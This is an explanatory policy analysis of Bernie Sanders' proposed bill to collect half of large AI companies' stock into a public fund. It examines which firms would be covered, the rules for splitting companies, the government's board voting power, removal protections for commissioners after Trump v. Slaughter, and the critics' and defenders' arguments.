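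The bill defines computing infrastructure as chips, and products containing chips, that will go into an AI data center or help to train or run AI models at scale. It gives computers, networking equipment and data storage as examples. Read literally, the definition also covers an AI data center's security cameras, since they contain chips. Whether a product counts depends on what the buyer does with it, which the seller may not know. A chip maker that sells through a distributor, for example, can't easily tell whether a chip will end up in an AI data center. The bill requires reports from businesses that buy more than about $25 million of AI products a year, which would help settle the question for the biggest customers.

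"AI services" has the most precise definition. It means developing, distributing or selling an AI model that took at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations to train. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion calculations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many. The Treasury would update the number every year, presumably lowering it, because better training methods need less computing for the same result.

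A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers doesn't develop, distribute or sell a model, so it probably wouldn't be covered. A company that sells legal software built on Anthropic's model is harder to classify. Its customers pay for answers and never receive the model, but a court could decide that selling access to the model counts as distributing it.

The advanced robotics category covers companies that research, produce or manufacture machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks "with partial or full independence from direct human control". The bill sets no minimum computing power for this category and never defines artificial intelligence, so both self-steering tractors and humanoid robots could count.

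### Which receipts count

Reason got the $200 million test wrong. It wrote that gross receipts allow Sanders to count "total money earned from all sources", which would make almost any large company with a small AI project liable. The text counts only receipts from the listed AI businesses. Leddy read it the same way in the tax trade press, and the U.S. Senate summary refers to $200 million in "related" receipts. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in grocery sales and $5 million from selling AI software would owe nothing. (Reason also contrasts gross receipts with revenue, but the two are nearly the same thing. It probably meant profit.)

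The rule for combining the AI receipts of related companies uses a test from a part of the tax code about hiring credits. U.S. Code's *Special rules* (2000) treats corporations as a single employer when they have more than 50 percent common ownership.

Reason's mistaken claim could turn out to be partly true in practice. The bill counts the receipts of any "trade or business" engaged in an AI activity, but doesn't define where one business ends and another begins. If the supermarket designed its own warehouse robots, and a court decided that the robots and the groceries were one business, all $10 billion would count.

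The bill makes this more likely because it borrows a broad definition of "trade or business". That definition, published on govinfo, includes research and "any activity in connection with a trade or business". It also includes some investing for income, so an investment partnership that made $200 million from AI startups might conceivably owe the Treasury a 50 percent stake in itself. The Treasury could rule out such readings by regulation, and the word "related" in the summary suggests that Sanders' office didn't mean to count groceries.

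### Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Tesla and Waymo

Nvidia would certainly owe the tax. It reported in November that data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue, or 93 percent. At that rate, it takes in $200 million about every four hours. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the other $8.2 billion came from "edge computing", which generally means computing in devices outside data centers. Some of the chips in that category may count as AI infrastructure or robotics, but Nvidia would have to separate the rest of the business, which would be a very large company in its own right.

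Dell would almost certainly owe it too, because a server bound for an AI data center fits the infrastructure definition exactly, and $200 million is little business for a company of Dell's size. Its office laptop business would have to go to a different company. Reason complains that the business models of Dell and the others predate OpenAI's, but a company's age has little to do with how much it earns from AI now.

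IBM's coverage is less certain. It sells computers and data storage, runs data centers and offers AI models to business customers, and any of these could bring it under the bill. But much of its work is advising companies on technology. If IBM charges a bank for help choosing a chatbot, that is an activity related to AI services in the ordinary sense of the words, even though IBM is not selling the model. IBM easily passes $200 million on a broad reading of the bill, but on a narrow reading, whether it does depends on sales figures that would have to be sorted by what each customer did with the product.

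Whether Tesla owes the tax depends mainly on the words "commercial or industrial". *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service*, a 2026 blog post, says Tesla's self-driving software requires a human behind the wheel at all times in California. That wouldn't exempt Tesla, since the bill requires only partial independence. But family cars, unlike robotaxis, usually don't carry paying passengers. If only robotaxis and factory robots count, Tesla may have little robotics revenue so far. If "commercial" covers anything sold for money, most of its car sales could count. Tesla might also qualify as a distributor of AI models if training its driving software took enough computing.

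Waymo's cars drive paying passengers without a human driver, so they easily meet the definition of advanced robotics. But the bill covers companies that research or build robots and doesn't mention companies that operate them. Waymo could argue that its fares come from operating taxis, but this would probably fail because it also develops the driving system. Having less than $200 million in fares wouldn't help Waymo either, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, controls it, and the bill would combine their AI receipts.

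The bill also appears to contain a drafting error in how it treats subsidiaries like Waymo. It combines related companies only to measure their receipts, and imposes the tax on "any" corporation that qualifies. Suppose an AI company owned all of a robotics subsidiary, and both qualified. The Treasury would receive half of each company. Because the parent would still own the other half of the subsidiary, the public would in effect own 75 percent of the subsidiary. A subsidiary one level further down would be 87.5 percent public. Regulations could presumably fix this, since nothing suggests that Sanders wants more than 50 percent.

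### The rules for splitting a company

Many of these companies also have businesses outside AI, and Sanders doesn't want the public to take half of those. According to the summary, the split is meant for "ensuring the public receives an ownership stake in only the AI business", and Roll Call explained it the same way. Without a split, Google's shareholders would lose half of its advertising business because Google also makes AI.

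The bill calls the remedy structural separation. A covered company would have to meet five conditions:

- It carries on no business except AI.
- It doesn't own shares in, lend to or otherwise finance any non-AI business.
- No entity engaged in a non-AI business holds it.
- It shares no officer or director with any entity that isn't a covered company.
- It takes part in no joint venture with an entity that isn't a covered company.

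The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, would have to make each company comply within 90 days of the bill becoming law, or of the company first meeting the definition. The FTC could not grant extensions or exceptions. AT&T had about two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in 1982.

The separation section contains no penalty for missing the deadline. The stock tax would still fall due, but the text imposes it on "the separated entity", which wouldn't exist without a split. Another sentence postpones any tax until the split is complete. The drafters probably meant the deadline to override that postponement, but the Treasury would still have to decide which part of the company the 50 percent stake applies to.

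Taken literally, several of the conditions are much stricter than their purpose requires. A chip maker could not give a hospital 30 days to pay an invoice, because that would be extending credit to a non-AI business. An OpenAI director who also sits on a museum's board would have to resign from one of the boards. Reason slightly overstates the personnel rule, which would not stop ordinary employees from working for both AI and non-AI businesses.

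The third condition could cause the most trouble, because the bill doesn't define "holds". A mutual fund company is in the business of investing, so read literally, the condition would bar mutual funds from owning Nvidia shares and give those that do 90 days to sell. The drafters can hardly have intended that. If "holds" means "controls", mutual funds could keep their shares, but a non-AI company could also keep a large minority stake in an AI lab. Weber and Levesque (2025), in *Cloud and Competition Policy*, discuss an FTC report on the partnerships that link Google, Amazon and Microsoft to Anthropic and OpenAI. The definition of "holds" would determine whether the non-AI halves of Google, Amazon and Microsoft could keep any shares in the labs.

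The condition on joint ventures would have odd results for Stargate, a project to build AI data centers. Its participants include OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and MGX, an investment group backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025) reported a Yale expert's opinion that the project violates antitrust law. If Stargate is a joint venture, Sanders' bill would push out SoftBank and MGX unless they qualified as AI companies themselves, but it would not stop the rivals from working together.

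### How Google would have to split

Google's work developing the Gemini models, designing AI chips and running data centers would clearly go to the new AI company. A data center that handles both Gemini and Gmail would probably go too, because the definition covers all the buildings and equipment at a site. Google would then rent space for Gmail from the new company.

Search is harder, because Google now uses Gemini to write answers above the usual links. R Street objects that "AI" is "baked into almost all their services", and that it isn't clear how a separation would work. The definition of AI services strengthens this objection. If showing people Gemini's answers counts as distributing the model, then search is an AI business, and it would remain one even if Gemini moved to a separate company. Google would then have to either move search into the AI company too or remove the answers from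 search.

Shareholders would lose more if search went to the AI company. Google could not own the AI company after the split, so it would probably give the AI company's shares to its own shareholders. Suppose Google is worth $3 trillion, and its AI business without search is worth $1 trillion. Someone with $300 of Google stock would end up with $200 in the remaining company and $100 in the AI company, which the tax would cut to $50. If search moved too, and made the AI company worth $2.5 trillion, the same person would lose $125 instead of $50.

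Shareholders would lose 50 cents of every dollar of value assigned to the AI business, so Google would want to assign as little to it as possible, and might remove AI from some products to keep them out. The Treasury would want the opposite, but the bill doesn't specify who would decide what belongs to the AI business. The FTC would enforce the split and the Treasury would write the tax rules, and the two agencies could disagree.

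### Whether a split would starve AI of money

R Street's warning that a split would cut off the internal subsidies for AI resembles an argument libertarians have made before about antitrust cases. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge* notes that Instagram brought in $32.4 billion for Meta in 2021, 27 percent of its revenue, and raises the question of who would pay for AI if Meta lost that income.

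Google's AI company would still receive some of the search business's money. The search company would have to pay it for Gemini's answers and for data centers, and buying a service isn't financing. It could also lend the AI company money. The bill stops an AI company from financing other businesses but apparently doesn't stop them from lending to it, although Reason describes the ban as if it applied in both directions.

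But these would be ordinary commercial deals. Google can now spend advertising profits on a model that may not earn anything for ten years, because its shareholders will own the results. A separate search company would not have that reason to wait, and would want interest. Google could instead move cash to the AI company before the split, but half of it would then belong to the public, so putting in $100 billion would cost Google's shareholders $50 billion. R Street is therefore right about subsidies, but "sever" is too strong, because money could still move between the companies through commercial deals.

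### The value of integrated companies

Depp objects in Truth on the Market that the bill would disrupt integrated firms, which often improve coordination and reduce transaction costs (the costs of finding trading partners, bargaining and enforcing contracts). Today, if Google's search team wants a faster version of Gemini, a manager can order one. After a split, two companies would have to agree on a price, who owns users' click data, and what happens if the model goes down.

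The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) makes a similar argument against a different bill, which would stop some platforms from favoring their own products. It says integrated features, such as maps in search results, often save users time and improve their experience, although they may displace independent competitors. An AI answer above the search links is a similar feature.

Some legal scholars and left-leaning policy groups think breaking up technology companies is worth these costs. D'Agostino (2026) argues in a law journal that courts should use structural separation against the technology giants more often. But people who favor separation in AI usually want something different from Sanders' version. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* describes separation as a way to stop big companies from owning several stages of a supply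 chain. For instance, it might bar cloud companies from the market for AI models, or chip designers from investing in AI developers.

Sanders' bill would keep those stages together. Google's AI company could keep its chips, data centers and models, and would lose only the products that aren't AI. Depp's objection is therefore weaker for engineering, because chip designers and model developers could still share an employer, but stronger for consumer products. For the same reason, the usual argument for breaking up these companies, which is about competition, does little to justify this break-up.

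Depp also warns that the bill would weaken the market for corporate control, in which buyers take over badly run companies and replace their managers. The separation rules would shrink that market considerably. A carmaker, for example, could not buy a self-driving company that owed the tax and then run it as part of its car business.

A simpler rule could limit the public's stake to AI without fully breaking up companies. Google could put its AI business in a subsidiary, give the Treasury half of the subsidiary's shares and keep the other half. But Google could then cheat the Treasury by underpaying the subsidiary for Gemini. If it paid $1 billion a year less than Gemini was worth, the subsidiary would lose $1 billion, half of it the public's, and Google's shareholders would gain $500 million. Preventing this is a good reason to require a strict separation of ownership, and probably the best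 defense of the bill's approach. But it would justify only rules about dealings between the two halves of a former company, and the bill's rules also apply to labs that have only ever done AI.

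## Government votes on company boards

After a company had split off its AI business and issued the new shares, seven federal commissioners would control half of the votes. Sanders wants them "to block decisions that hurt the American people" and to push for policies that help, according to the bill summary quoted in Newsday. Many critics object to this voting power more than to the government's financial stake. With half the votes, the government might have a lot of say over what a chatbot tells people, while it would have little if it only collected dividends.

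### Choosing the commissioners

Two congressional leaders would write the lists from which the president picks the commissioners:

| Seat | Who writes the list |
| --- | --- |
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labor | Senate majority leader |
| Experience managing a large fund | Speaker of the House |
| Experience with AI | Senate majority leader |
| Privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
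| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

For the last five seats, the leader must consult the chair of a relevant committee and its senior minority member, but can ignore their advice. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists, though Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the commission bipartisan. The bill doesn't set a minimum length for a list, so those leaders could submit one name for each seat and leave the president no choice.

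The limit of four commissioners from any one party is also weaker than it sounds, because four is a majority of seven and the other three don't have to come from the opposing party. Four Democrats and three independents who usually vote with Democrats, as Sanders does, would satisfy the limit.

An earlier R Street Institute article objected that the government doesn't employ AI experts who can run technology companies better than the industry's pioneers. The bill reserves one seat for someone with AI experience, but it excludes anyone who has worked for a covered company in the past two years. This restriction is a sensible guard against conflicts of interest, but it excludes most of the people who know how the newest models work.

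The commissioners would choose "qualified individuals" to represent the fund on company boards but could not take the seats themselves. The U.S. Senate text doesn't specify the qualifications. It also doesn't apply the commissioners' conflict-of-interest rules to these representatives, so one could leave a board and take a job at the same company the next day. If the bill covered 100 companies and the fund won five seats at each, the commission would have 500 directorships to fill.

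### What half the votes can do

With half the votes, the fund would be just short of a majority. Suppose a company has 200 shares and the fund owns 100. A merger usually needs the approval of more than half of all shares, so the fund could stop any merger but could not force one through if every private shareholder opposed it. Similarly, with five of ten directors, the fund's representatives could keep the board from hiring a chief executive but could not hire their own candidate without another director's vote.

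In elections for directors, however, half the shares can be enough to win. These elections usually count only the votes cast, and many small investors never vote. If the owners of 20 private shares didn't vote, the fund would have 100 of the 180 votes cast, or 56 percent, and could fill every seat up for election.

On 9 June, the Washington Examiner called the stake "effectively a controlling interest", which is about right, at least for companies with many scattered shareholders, such as Nvidia. The fund would have less power over a company whose founders held a large block of shares and always voted. But buybacks could also push the fund's stake above 50 percent.

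The bill leaves unclear how many board seats the fund would get. In his op-ed, Bernie Sanders promised "equal representation", a phrase that Sanders and Schneier quote. Reason says the number must match the government's stake. But the bill requires the commission to elect representatives "in the largest number" that its shares entitle it to, without specifying half of each board. With a 50 percent stake, the fund might win no seats if every private owner voted against its candidates, because the vote would tie, but it might win all of them if a few private owners did not vote.

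### Voting against profits

Directors normally have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. Each of the fund's representatives, by contrast, "shall act to advance" five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among the covered companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Under the bill, advancing these goals is proper even when it "conflicts with the financial interests of the company" or its other owners.

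Reason reads this as requiring representatives to vote for the goals whatever the cost. It argues that a business acting against its own financial interests can hardly stay profitable, so the bill would ensure that its own fund failed.

Reason is right that representatives must pursue the goals. But the clause about conflicts only permits a representative to sacrifice profit for one of the goals. It doesn't require her to do so whenever the two conflict, and the bill doesn't rank the goals. Reason also quotes "financial solvency" as one of the five goals without considering its effect. A representative who bankrupted a company to protect its workers would fail to meet that goal, and probably the worker welfare goal too.

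Solvency is a low standard, though, because it only means being able to pay one's debts. A company worth $1 trillion after debts could lose 90 percent of that value and still be solvent. If every company in the fund lost that much, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,020 to $102. The solvency goal might save the companies from ruin, but earning a good return for the public is not among the representatives' listed goals.

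Because the fund would own half of each company, the commission would have some reason to care about costs. If a safety measure cost a company $2 billion, the fund would bear $1 billion of that, or about $3 per American. A regulator that owned no stock would bear none of it, so the commission might be more careful. But it would still be too willing to spend the private owners' money. If the measure were worth $1.2 billion to the public, the public would come out $200 million ahead, while the private owners would lose $1 billion.

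The private owners would have trouble suing. The bill protects representatives from any liability or challenge "on the ground that" they advanced the goals, and it gives the whole board's actions the same protection. The owners could presumably still sue a director who took a bribe. But if a board delayed a profitable product and cited public safety, they could not argue in court that it had wrongly put safety ahead of their money.

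The bill would let a director delay a product even if she admits that the delay is bad for the company. This changes the law less than it may seem to, because American courts already defer heavily to directors' business judgment. A director can already justify a delay by saying that an accident would hurt the company's reputation, and a judge will rarely second-guess her.

The clause also exempts the fund's representatives from the rule that directors of public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The companies' other directors would still have to follow that rule.

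### Control of information

On 3 June, Whittington accused Sanders in the Washington Examiner of wanting to "seize the means of information". He wrote that tyrannies control what people can find out, and that the government should not control AI any more than it should control newspapers. Six days later, the Washington Examiner asked what officials could do with a giant stake in AI companies if they had already pressured technology companies into censoring "disinformation" during a pandemic.

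The bill's text, published after both articles, gives this objection more support than either critic had. None of the five goals mentions free speech, accuracy or political neutrality. One goal is public safety, and officials in a pandemic would say that false medical claims endanger the public. If a board made its company's chatbot refuse to discuss a disputed vaccine study and cited public safety, the bill would protect the decision from a shareholder lawsuit.

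The public might not find out who was responsible. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but shareholders rarely vote on what a chatbot says. Managers, and sometimes the board, make those decisions. The bill also requires a yearly report on board activity, but only by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of a covered company, and it elsewhere forbids commissioners to serve on those boards. Read literally, the bill would therefore produce an empty report and require no disclosure from the representatives who did sit on boards.

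The First Amendment would still bind the commission, but proving that it had caused a change in a chatbot's answers would be hard. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over the government's pressure on social media companies during the pandemic because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the pressure caused the censorship. The First Amendment probably wouldn't bind the company itself, because the government would appoint only half of its directors. The Court held in 1995 that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, partly because the government appoints a majority of Amtrak's directors.

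Whittington also claims that the free market keeps AI honest, because customers won't use systems that aren't "absolutely truthful". But more than a billion people use AI systems, all of which make mistakes. If customers were that demanding, they would also abandon a chatbot that repeated government propaganda, so the commission could do little damage.

Users could switch only if another company's chatbot were different, and the Washington Examiner expects the companies to "largely act in concert" once the government owns part of all of them. The bill addresses this by barring the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or "has the effect of coordinating", how they compete. That would probably rule out a common price for chatbots, but it is much less certain that a shared policy on medical answers counts as competitive conduct.

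The same rule creates a problem for Sanders, who wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. If the commission delayed a new OpenAI model for safety testing, customers could move to Anthropic, so the commission would want to delay Anthropic's model too. But companies compete partly through when they release products, so using the commission's votes to delay both models would be coordination. The bill might therefore forbid the commission from slowing competing companies together, which is what Sanders most wants it to do.

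### The charge of fascism

*Why Bernie Sanders’s AI Bill Is Fascistic and Dangerous*, an article by Amirhossein Eshtiaghi in the libertarian Mises Institute's Mises Wire, defines fascism as an economic system in which the state directs companies that still look private. Eshtiaghi argues that Hitler and Mussolini controlled production this way without replacing the managers, and that Sanders' bill would do the same for AI.

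This definition of fascism is too broad. According to the People's Policy Project, the Norwegian state owns about 54 percent of the telephone company Telenor and 34 percent of the bank DNB, and almost nobody calls Norway fascist. The think tank would prefer to call the AI companies partial state-owned enterprises, which is more accurate.

Eshtiaghi also gets some of the history wrong. He says the Nazis nationalized nearly half of the German economy, but in the mid-1930s they sold the state's shares in several large banks and a major steel company. They could control businesses without owning shares because they had abolished elections, independent courts and trade unions. An owner who refused an order could lose his company or go to prison. The private owners of an American AI company could still vote against the commission, campaign against the politicians who chose it and challenge many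 of its actions in court.

His argument is stronger on responsibility. If a company looks private, people will blame its chief executive for decisions that the commission may have made, whereas a government that owns an entire railroad can't easily deny running it.

Eshtiaghi also warns that a government with a stake could collect users' information "freely and without any obstacles". That overstates the risk, since the bill doesn't repeal any privacy law and reserves a seat for a privacy expert. But directors normally have broad access to company records, and the bill doesn't say what the fund's representatives may pass on to other parts of the government.

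### After the next election

Eshtiaghi reminds the bill's left-wing supporters, who may imagine commissioners they like, that the power would belong to the state rather than to their party, and could pass to Donald Trump or someone similar. Dean Baker makes the same point from the left, asking why any progressive would want to give Trump more power and noting that Americans have already elected him twice.

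To protect the commission, the bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", wording copied from the Federal Trade Commission law. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in the Federal Trade Commission law.

In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members. He said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire the officials who exercise it. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected members of independent agencies.

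The ruling doesn't automatically cover Sanders' commission. The Court called the FTC an executive agency because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. The commission would vote shares, as a pension fund does, and would do none of these things. The Court also said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it declined to define the limits of that power.

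But a defender would have trouble persuading this Court. The commission would be part of the Treasury, manage trillions of dollars in public property and use it to pursue Congress's goals inside private companies. That role fits rather well with the Court's view, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties".

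Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the drafters modeled the commission on the Federal Reserve to shield it from political pressure. The Federal Reserve kept its removal protection in a separate decision on the same day as *Slaughter*. It is the only exception so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the currency in the country's early decades.

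That history doesn't help Sanders much. The federal government owned part of the First Bank but didn't run it, because the directors answered only to the private shareholders. Sanders wants the government to both own stock in companies and run them. The dissenters in *Slaughter* cited a closer precedent, the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt. The majority answered that the president could remove the commission's members too.

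Congress couldn't easily solve the problem by giving the shares to the Federal Reserve itself, which would then vote on matters such as chatbot safety that have very little to do with monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the Court also barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

If a court struck down the limit on firing commissioners, the rest of the commission would probably survive. The Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that it has usually removed only the unconstitutional protection and left the agency in place. The commission would still hold half the votes in every large AI company, but it would answer to the president.

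The party limit wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't require a president to fill empty seats. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in the conservative Daily Signal, Smith (2026) mentions a similar rule at the FTC, where no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. Trump fired the Democratic commissioners, which left only Republicans and didn't break the rule. A president could likewise fire the three commissioners from outside his party and keep the other four.

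Even if the protection survived, whoever was president when the commissioners' terms ended could replace all seven. The terms would last five years, compared with 14 for Federal Reserve governors, and the bill doesn't stagger them, so they would all end at about the same time.

Congress could still make the commission more independent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Sanders' bill includes neither requirement. If the commission needed five of its seven votes to act, four members of one party would have to persuade at least one other commissioner. A president with the power to fire commissioners might then be able to stop the commission from acting, but he couldn't use it to carry out his own decisions.

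If the commission couldn't vote the government's 50 percent stake, no covered company could merge, because a merger needs the votes of more than half of all shares. Many companies also can't hold a valid shareholder meeting unless more than half of their shares are represented.

### Bailouts

The R Street Institute thinks a government stake in AI companies would create moral hazard, in which people take more risk because they expect someone else to bear the losses. Lenders would assume that Washington would protect its investment, so they would watch the companies less closely, and managers would borrow more and make riskier bets. Kimball likewise warned in the Washington Examiner on 30 June that the government would favor these companies at taxpayers' expense.

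The drafters anticipated the objection. The bill says that no money in the fund may help a company that is insolvent, or prevent a company from failing. R Street doubts that investors would believe this, because they have ignored similar statements before. Its example is the government-sponsored enterprises, private companies that Congress created to support lending. The best known are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from banks. Their bonds carried a notice that the United States did not guarantee them. In 2008 the government rescued both companies anyway, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. (It has since received more than that back.)

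Like the notice, the bill's clause covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still use ordinary tax revenue to save an AI company, and the Defense Department could still give a struggling one a generous contract. The clause also doesn't address Kimball's worry, which is broader than bailouts. A government that owned half of Nvidia might weaken a safety rule or impose a tariff on foreign chips long before Nvidia was in any danger of failing.

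Still, R Street's example doesn't show that government stock ownership causes bailouts. Private shareholders owned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when the government rescued them. It stepped in because their collapse would have wrecked the housing market, and it might rescue a huge AI company for similar reasons whether or not the bill passed.

A bailout would also be a poor way to protect the fund's investment. Suppose an AI company has $80 billion in debts and its assets fall to $70 billion, making its stock worthless. If taxpayers gave it $20 billion, the first $10 billion would cover the shortfall on its debts. The other $10 billion would belong to the shareholders, and the fund would own half of that. Taxpayers would have spent $20 billion to get $5 billion in stock, so a government that cared only about the fund's value would let the company fail.

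Politicians also care about jobs and whether people get their dividend checks. R Street argues that the commission would be "on the hook" for a set dividend to voters, and that a president would push companies toward short-sighted policies as an election approached.

The yearly payment would depend on the fund's market value, so a president would have more reason to raise share prices than profits. The bill uses the average of twelve month-end values, so raising prices just before an election would have little effect, even though the federal fiscal year ends on 30 September, about five weeks before Election Day. If the fund's value jumped 20 percent in September alone, each person's payment would rise by about $17. To raise it by $200, the president would have to keep prices 20 percent higher all year.

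The representatives' instruction to pursue financial solvency should also discourage them from approving reckless borrowing. R Street doubts that a regulator can restrain risk while also delivering payments to voters. The free-share rule would make that harder by encouraging companies to borrow.

The government might create more moral hazard by buying shares than by collecting them as a tax. In an article about Trump's interest in a partnership with AI companies, Fortune (2026) described a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer". It acknowledged that Sanders would at least collect the stock through a tax. His bill would therefore give no cash to a company in trouble.

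### Regulating companies the government partly owns

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, shares Sanders' goals of democratic control over AI and a fairer distribution of its profits, and is not a conservative critic. But after the bill came out, he called the approach "absolutely nutty" in an interview with The Center Square. He predicted that the tech oligarchs would stay in control, and that the only difference would be the government's conflict of interest in regulating them.

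Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in the Guardian on 8 June that the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do, because if Nvidia doubled in value, so would the government's stake. They cited Norway, where they think the government's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change, and American public pension funds, whose legal duty to make money outweighs any wish to serve the public.

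The bill partly addresses this argument. Unlike pension fund managers, the representatives would have no overriding duty to make money, and the bill would protect them if they put safety first. But the five goals would bind only the commission and its representatives. Congress writes most of the rules for AI, and its members answer to voters who would be getting checks. A safety law that cut the companies' value by 10 percent would cost the fund $700 billion and each American about $100 a year. Voters might accept that, but AI lobbyists would certainly use it to argue against the law.

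Schneier is less convincing about control. A founder who now holds a majority of the votes would lose that majority, and the commission could block mergers and perhaps dismiss directors. That is a large change even if the commission couldn't dictate what a company does.

His alternative is to tax AI companies in cash and separately build a public AI system to compete with theirs. He and his co-author point to Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions, although they admit it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models. A cash tax would also create a conflict of interest, since the revenue would grow with the industry, but it wouldn't put government officials on company boards.

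### Jacobin's defense of public ownership

The most direct reply to these objections is Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up*, which the People's Policy Project published on its own site on 26 June. It argues that critics contradict one another. Some say a government with a stake would chase profits and regulate too little, while others say it would ignore profits and interfere too much.

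Schneier and Reason disagree on this, but both could be right. The commission might impose expensive rules inside companies while Congress, worried about the checks, declined to pass industry-wide safety laws. The article answers that a government's behavior as an owner depends on what its officials want. That is true, and it is why Baker objects to giving such power to officials he doesn't trust.

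In reply to Baker, the article argues that private ownership doesn't protect companies from Trump. Baker's example of a company giving in to Trump was the television network CBS, in which the government owns no stock. Trump also shut down Anthropic's Fable model, though the government owns no part of Anthropic. By contrast, the article says he has done little with the enterprises the government does own. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, his most important act was to stop the outsourcing of some technology jobs.

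These examples show that a president can already badly harm a private company, which weakens the claim that the bill would end the industry's independence, but they don't show that giving him more power would be harmless. According to the article, the stakes Trump has acquired in 29 companies are worth about $27 billion altogether. Sanders' fund would be about 260 times as large, and an AI company has much more influence than a power company over what people read and believe.

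Each side picks convenient examples of how well governments run businesses. The Washington Examiner cites Amtrak, which had an operating loss of nearly $600 million last year, and the Postal Service, which has lost $118 billion since 2007. The People's Policy Project replies that the Tennessee Valley Authority and Norway's Equinor make substantial profits, and that the Postal Service loses money because it has purposes other than profit. Sanders' commission would also have other purposes, but the yearly checks in his plan depend on the companies keeping their value.

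The article is most persuasive when it explains what ownership adds to regulation. A law or a new rule can take years, while an owner can intervene immediately in a single decision. Trump used special rights in U.S. Steel to keep one plant in Illinois open. The article presents this speed and precision as an advantage with a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A libertarian would reply that laws take years partly because people get a chance to object, and that a commissioner who can call a director about a single chatbot answer doesn't have to give them that chance.

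## Disagreement on the right over government stakes

Libertarians had been making many of these arguments against a Republican president, Donald Trump, since August 2025. By the time Sanders published his op-ed, the Trump administration had taken or announced stakes in more than 20 companies. Four days later, Trump said he also liked the idea of a public share in AI companies, which was awkward for conservatives who had just attacked Sanders for proposing one.

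### Trump's stakes in companies

In February 2025, Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce Departments to plan a national sovereign wealth fund. President Biden's aides had worked on a similar proposal the year before. Trump's fund still didn't exist in June 2026. DeHaven, at the Cato Institute, complains that the administration instead built an ad hoc portfolio of company stakes, which let it avoid asking Congress for a formal fund with rules on money and disclosure.

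The best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the company agreed to give the government 10 percent of its stock in exchange for $8.9 billion in unpaid grants, according to Fox Business' *Republicans clash over Trump's Intel stake*. The grants came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip making. Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren had tried to amend that law to require subsidized companies to give the government stock, rights to buy stock, or senior debt. The amendment failed, but Trump later negotiated a similar arrangement with Intel.

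Republicans split over the Intel deal. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio later called it "brilliant", arguing that Biden would have handed over the money and received nothing. Senator Rand Paul called it a "terrible idea", the Washington Examiner reported in *Some Republicans push back on US acquisition of Intel stake*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted that the deal was not socialism, the free-market economists Mitchell and Boettke asked what socialism was, if not public ownership of the means of production. Republican congressional leaders John Thune and Mike Johnson did not respond to questions for Fox Business' *GOP leaders silent on Trump's Intel stake despite fury on Capitol Hill*.

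### Trump's interest in AI companies

On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that a federal stake in the big AI companies could be a partnership with the public. "It would make 'em rich," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026). He also expected people to like AI better if they benefited from its success.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting something similar to officials since early 2025, and has also discussed it with Sanders. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, describes the plan as a voluntary donation, which some in the industry expected to be between 1 and 5 percent of each company's stock. Latitude Media reported that the government would get no votes or board seats. Trump said he had spoken to all the companies, but Nolan passes on a report that his announcement caught Anthropic off guard and that it was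 not discussing a donation. (Anthropic had proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, as Sanders pointed out in his op-ed, but that is a long way from offering its own shares.)

A donated 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about $183 per American. If the government paid out 5 percent of that each year, as in Sanders' plan, each person would get about $9 a year. Similar donations from Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic would raise the yearly payment to about $90, less than a tenth of what Sanders promises.

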